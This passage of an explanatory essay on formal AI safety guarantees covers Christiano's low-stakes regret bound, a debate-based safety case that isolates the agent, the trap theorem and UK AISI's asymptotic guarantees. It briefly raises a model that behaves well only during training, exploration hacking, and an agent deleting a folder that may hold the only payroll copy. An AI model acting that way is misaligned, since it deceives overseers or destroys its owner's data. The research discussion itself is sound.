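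This plan works only if the stakes are low. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, defines the goal as a total loss, compared with a model that does what people want, of order

ρ · k · √T,

where ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between retrainings, and T is the total number of decisions. If a decision can cost at most one hour of staff time and k is 1,000, then, ignoring constants, the bound after a million decisions is a million hours, which is no better than getting every decision wrong. After ten billion decisions, it is 0.01 hours per decision. Even then, an agent that has lost less than the bound allows can make a long run of mistakes without violating it.

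If one decision can destroy the customer database, ρ is enormous and the bound is useless, because the damage comes before retraining. Buhl and colleagues keep ρ small by cutting off the agent's outside connections and resetting the data centre. They acknowledge that a high-stakes setting would need a different argument, one that could rule out a model that behaves well only during training.

Christiano's argument also has a gap for neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, has a proven regret bound of this form when the loss function is convex, but neural networks have non-convex loss functions. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway and finds the experiments so far broadly consistent with that. A system can still do harm when the stakes are low, and Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of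 tiny changes that nobody understands.

### What these theorems are good for

Stating a safety claim as a theorem forces its author to list everything that has to be true. Buhl and colleagues arrive at four claims:

- Training has taught the debaters to play so well that neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
- At that point, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps that share small in use.
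- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

A critic can attack each claim separately. In the discussion under UK AISI's research agenda, one participant reports that this exercise made exploration hacking seem like a larger part of the problem than it had before.

Impossibility results such as the trap theorem also save designers from searching for something that doesn't exist.

A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* doubts that the trap theorem matters in practice. The class of all computable environments includes worlds in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter is certain that they won't, and so sees no need for such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replies that we are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The file agent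 faces such a choice even if physics never changes. An unlabelled folder might contain rubbish or the only copy of the payroll. Deleting it to find out would be dangerous, but the agent could ask its owner instead.

The theory can also help researchers decide what to aim for. Cohen and colleagues argue that people working on safe exploration need to specify what they are trying to achieve, because the familiar goals are unsuitable. They say that even experimental work is in a sense "deeply aimless" if researchers don't know which formal results are possible.

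UK AISI has made what it calls asymptotic guarantees an initial focus of its alignment research. These are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The institute thinks tests on current models may be too weak to establish safety and full formal verification may be too hard, so it hopes to combine asymptotic guarantees with experiments. It says it is "currently far" from being able to build safety cases on these guarantees.

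One commenter on Cohen's post suggests that an agent should instead aim to match the best algorithm in a class that excludes algorithms designed to find the very best policy, since these are the ones that fall into traps. The commenter couldn't find a suitable class. Even the class of all fast algorithms includes one that happens to choose the best policy by luck. The mentor guarantees avoid this difficulty by comparing the agent with its mentor.
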